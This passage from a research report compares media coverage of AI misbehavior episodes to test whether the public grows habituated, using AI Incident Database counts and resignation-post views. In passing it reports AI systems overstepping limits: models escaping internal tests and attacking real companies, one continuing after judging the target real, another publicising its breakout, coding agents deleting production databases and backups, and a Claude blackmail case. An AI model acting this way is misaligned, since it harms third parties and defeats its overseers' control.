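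The six episodes are all more than a year old, so their counts have probably settled, and the dates of the counts matter less than they would for newer episodes. On the AI Incident Database's page on Anthropic, the entries for two break-ins by Claude models rose from 4 reports each on 12 August 2026 to 16 each by 2 December. Over the same months, the entry for a cyber-espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 stayed at 34.

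### Which pairs are similar enough to compare

Gemini and Grok are the most similar of the six episodes for the AIID's purposes. In both cases a chatbot from a well-known company produced offensive material, the company reversed course within days, and the story became part of a political argument. The same editor handled both entries. Coverage was almost equal, at 30 articles for Gemini and 33 for Grok.

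Equal coverage does not imply an equal reaction, because praising Hitler seems worse than drawing inaccurate soldiers. If Grok's posts were one step more severe, and each step raised coverage by 50 percent, Grok should have received 45 articles, and its actual count would be 27 percent below that. The AIID's selective rules for adding reports may also hide a larger difference in coverage.

Growth in AI news could also change the result. A monthly total of AI articles covering all the episodes would be needed to make the adjustment, and that is another gap. It is still possible to calculate how much AI news would have to grow to cancel each rise:

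| Comparison | Articles | Growth in AI news that would cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Bing (threats entry only) and Grok | 5 and 33 | 6.6-fold |
| Bing (all three entries) and Grok | At least 13 and 33 | At most 2.5-fold |
| Gemini and Grok | 30 and 33 | 1.1-fold |
| Gemini and AI Overviews | 30 and 6 | Already a fall |

These figures assume that coverage of an episode grows in proportion to the volume of AI news. If coverage grows only with the square root of that volume, AI news would have to expand about 6.4-fold to cancel a rise from 13 articles to 33. The apparent increase from Bing to Grok could therefore remain or disappear after the adjustment, depending on how the researcher treats the entries and the growth of AI news.

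The number of reports fell by 80 percent between the two Google episodes in 2024, which were three months apart. The company and the editor were the same, and AI news had little time to grow. But 17 of Gemini's 35 reports date from 22 February, the day Google paused Gemini's image generation, and many of them lead with the pause. Elon Musk's complaints that Gemini was "woke" gave reporters another angle. The glue advice was funny but did not start a comparable political fight. We can't separate the effects of these differences from fatigue with only one pair of episodes.

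Two Grok episodes provide a better-controlled comparison, because they involved the same chatbot on the same platform two months apart. In May 2025 Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and the AIID has 22 reports about that. It has 34 about the July posts. Habituation should have led to fewer reports the second time, but the July posts were more extreme, and journalists who had covered the first episode may have been quicker to cover the second.

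Neither Claude's blackmail nor Replit's deletion has an obvious counterpart in 2023. Comparing Replit's deletion with Bing's threats would mostly measure the difference between a story for software engineers and one for the general public. Even a similar incident from the same month as Replit's, in which Google's coding tool Gemini CLI deleted a user's files, has only one report in the AIID.

Two episodes outside the list would make closer matches:

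- In February 2024 Microsoft investigated bizarre, disturbing and sometimes harmful responses from Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot, as Davalos and Bass (2024) reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*. The company and the type of misbehavior were the same as a year earlier.
- In April 2026 a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

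A researcher could count coverage of both pairs in a fixed panel of outlets. If PocketOS received much less coverage than Replit despite losing its backups too, that would be some evidence of habituation. A drop from Bing to Copilot would be harder to interpret. Bing's threats came just after a major product launch, while the Copilot story broke within a week of Google pausing Gemini's pictures. Reporters may have been too busy with Gemini to write about Copilot, or more interested in it because of Gemini.

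### Grok's images and the laboratory break-ins of 2026

In January 2026, the next Grok scandal interrupted the decline in attention. Booth cites one estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

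This government response is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had stopped noticing Grok's failures, although government action is not a measure of attention. It doesn't rule out habituation, because a public tired of offensive posts could still react strongly to sexual pictures of children, a new and more serious harm. The episode also differs from the others because Grok was doing what its users had asked.

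Tests at AI companies provide a second check. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes models at the two companies that escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies. The AIID has three entries for Anthropic's cases, all dated 30 July 2026. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database and continued its attack after recognizing that the target was probably real.

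Each of the three entries had 16 reports by December. Since the cases became public together, many of the same articles may appear in all three entries, so a total of 48 would probably overstate the coverage. An earlier case from April, in which a Claude model posted on public websites details of how it had broken out of a test environment, had only 3 reports.

For Anthropic's tests, the database therefore lists no incident for May 2025, 3 reports for April 2026 and 16 for July. Reports increased, but so did the harm, which went from affecting an imaginary engineer to affecting real companies. The database's admission rules explain why there is no count for the first case. The July cases are evidence against the prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares that further escape attempts won't be news.

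### Three resignations and their audiences

No study appears to have compared public reactions to successive episodes of AI misbehavior from 2023 to 2025. The nearest published comparison is about warnings from researchers who left AI companies. Fortune (2026) compared how many views their resignation posts received on X:

| Researcher | Company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
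| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon's post drew about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's had seven months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) put its views at over 115 million on 9 September. Someone who compared the episodes in the spring of 2026, before Coxon's post, would have found a fall of more than 80 percent and might have concluded that the public was tired of such warnings.

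The comparison is rough because Fortune doesn't say what period Leike's views cover, and Sharma's count stops after two days. A longer count for Leike would only make Coxon's lead look smaller than it was, and views after the second day are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap with Sharma. A more serious problem is that a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, which depends heavily on what the platform recommends. The figures don't show how many people read the post or cared about it.

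The surge also appears to have extended beyond X. The Associated Press covered the resignation in Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, dated 15 September, was headlined "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye".

The attention Coxon's resignation drew shows that interest in the dangers of AI could rise sharply after years of similar warnings. It can't show how people would have reacted to another hostile chatbot, because a resignation is not an episode of misbehavior. Fortune saw little new in Coxon's argument and attributed the greater interest to the argument's reach and a more receptive political climate. The July break-ins may have helped create that climate. If so, earlier episodes made the public more, not less, responsive to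 a later warning.

The resignation also complicates extending the data into 2026. AIM recorded it as a hazard in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although no AI system had misbehaved. A chart of all AIM coverage, or of searches for "AI risk", would therefore include a September surge unrelated to any new episode. Researchers should exclude the resignation when calculating reports per episode and record it as a competing story for any misbehavior that became public that month.
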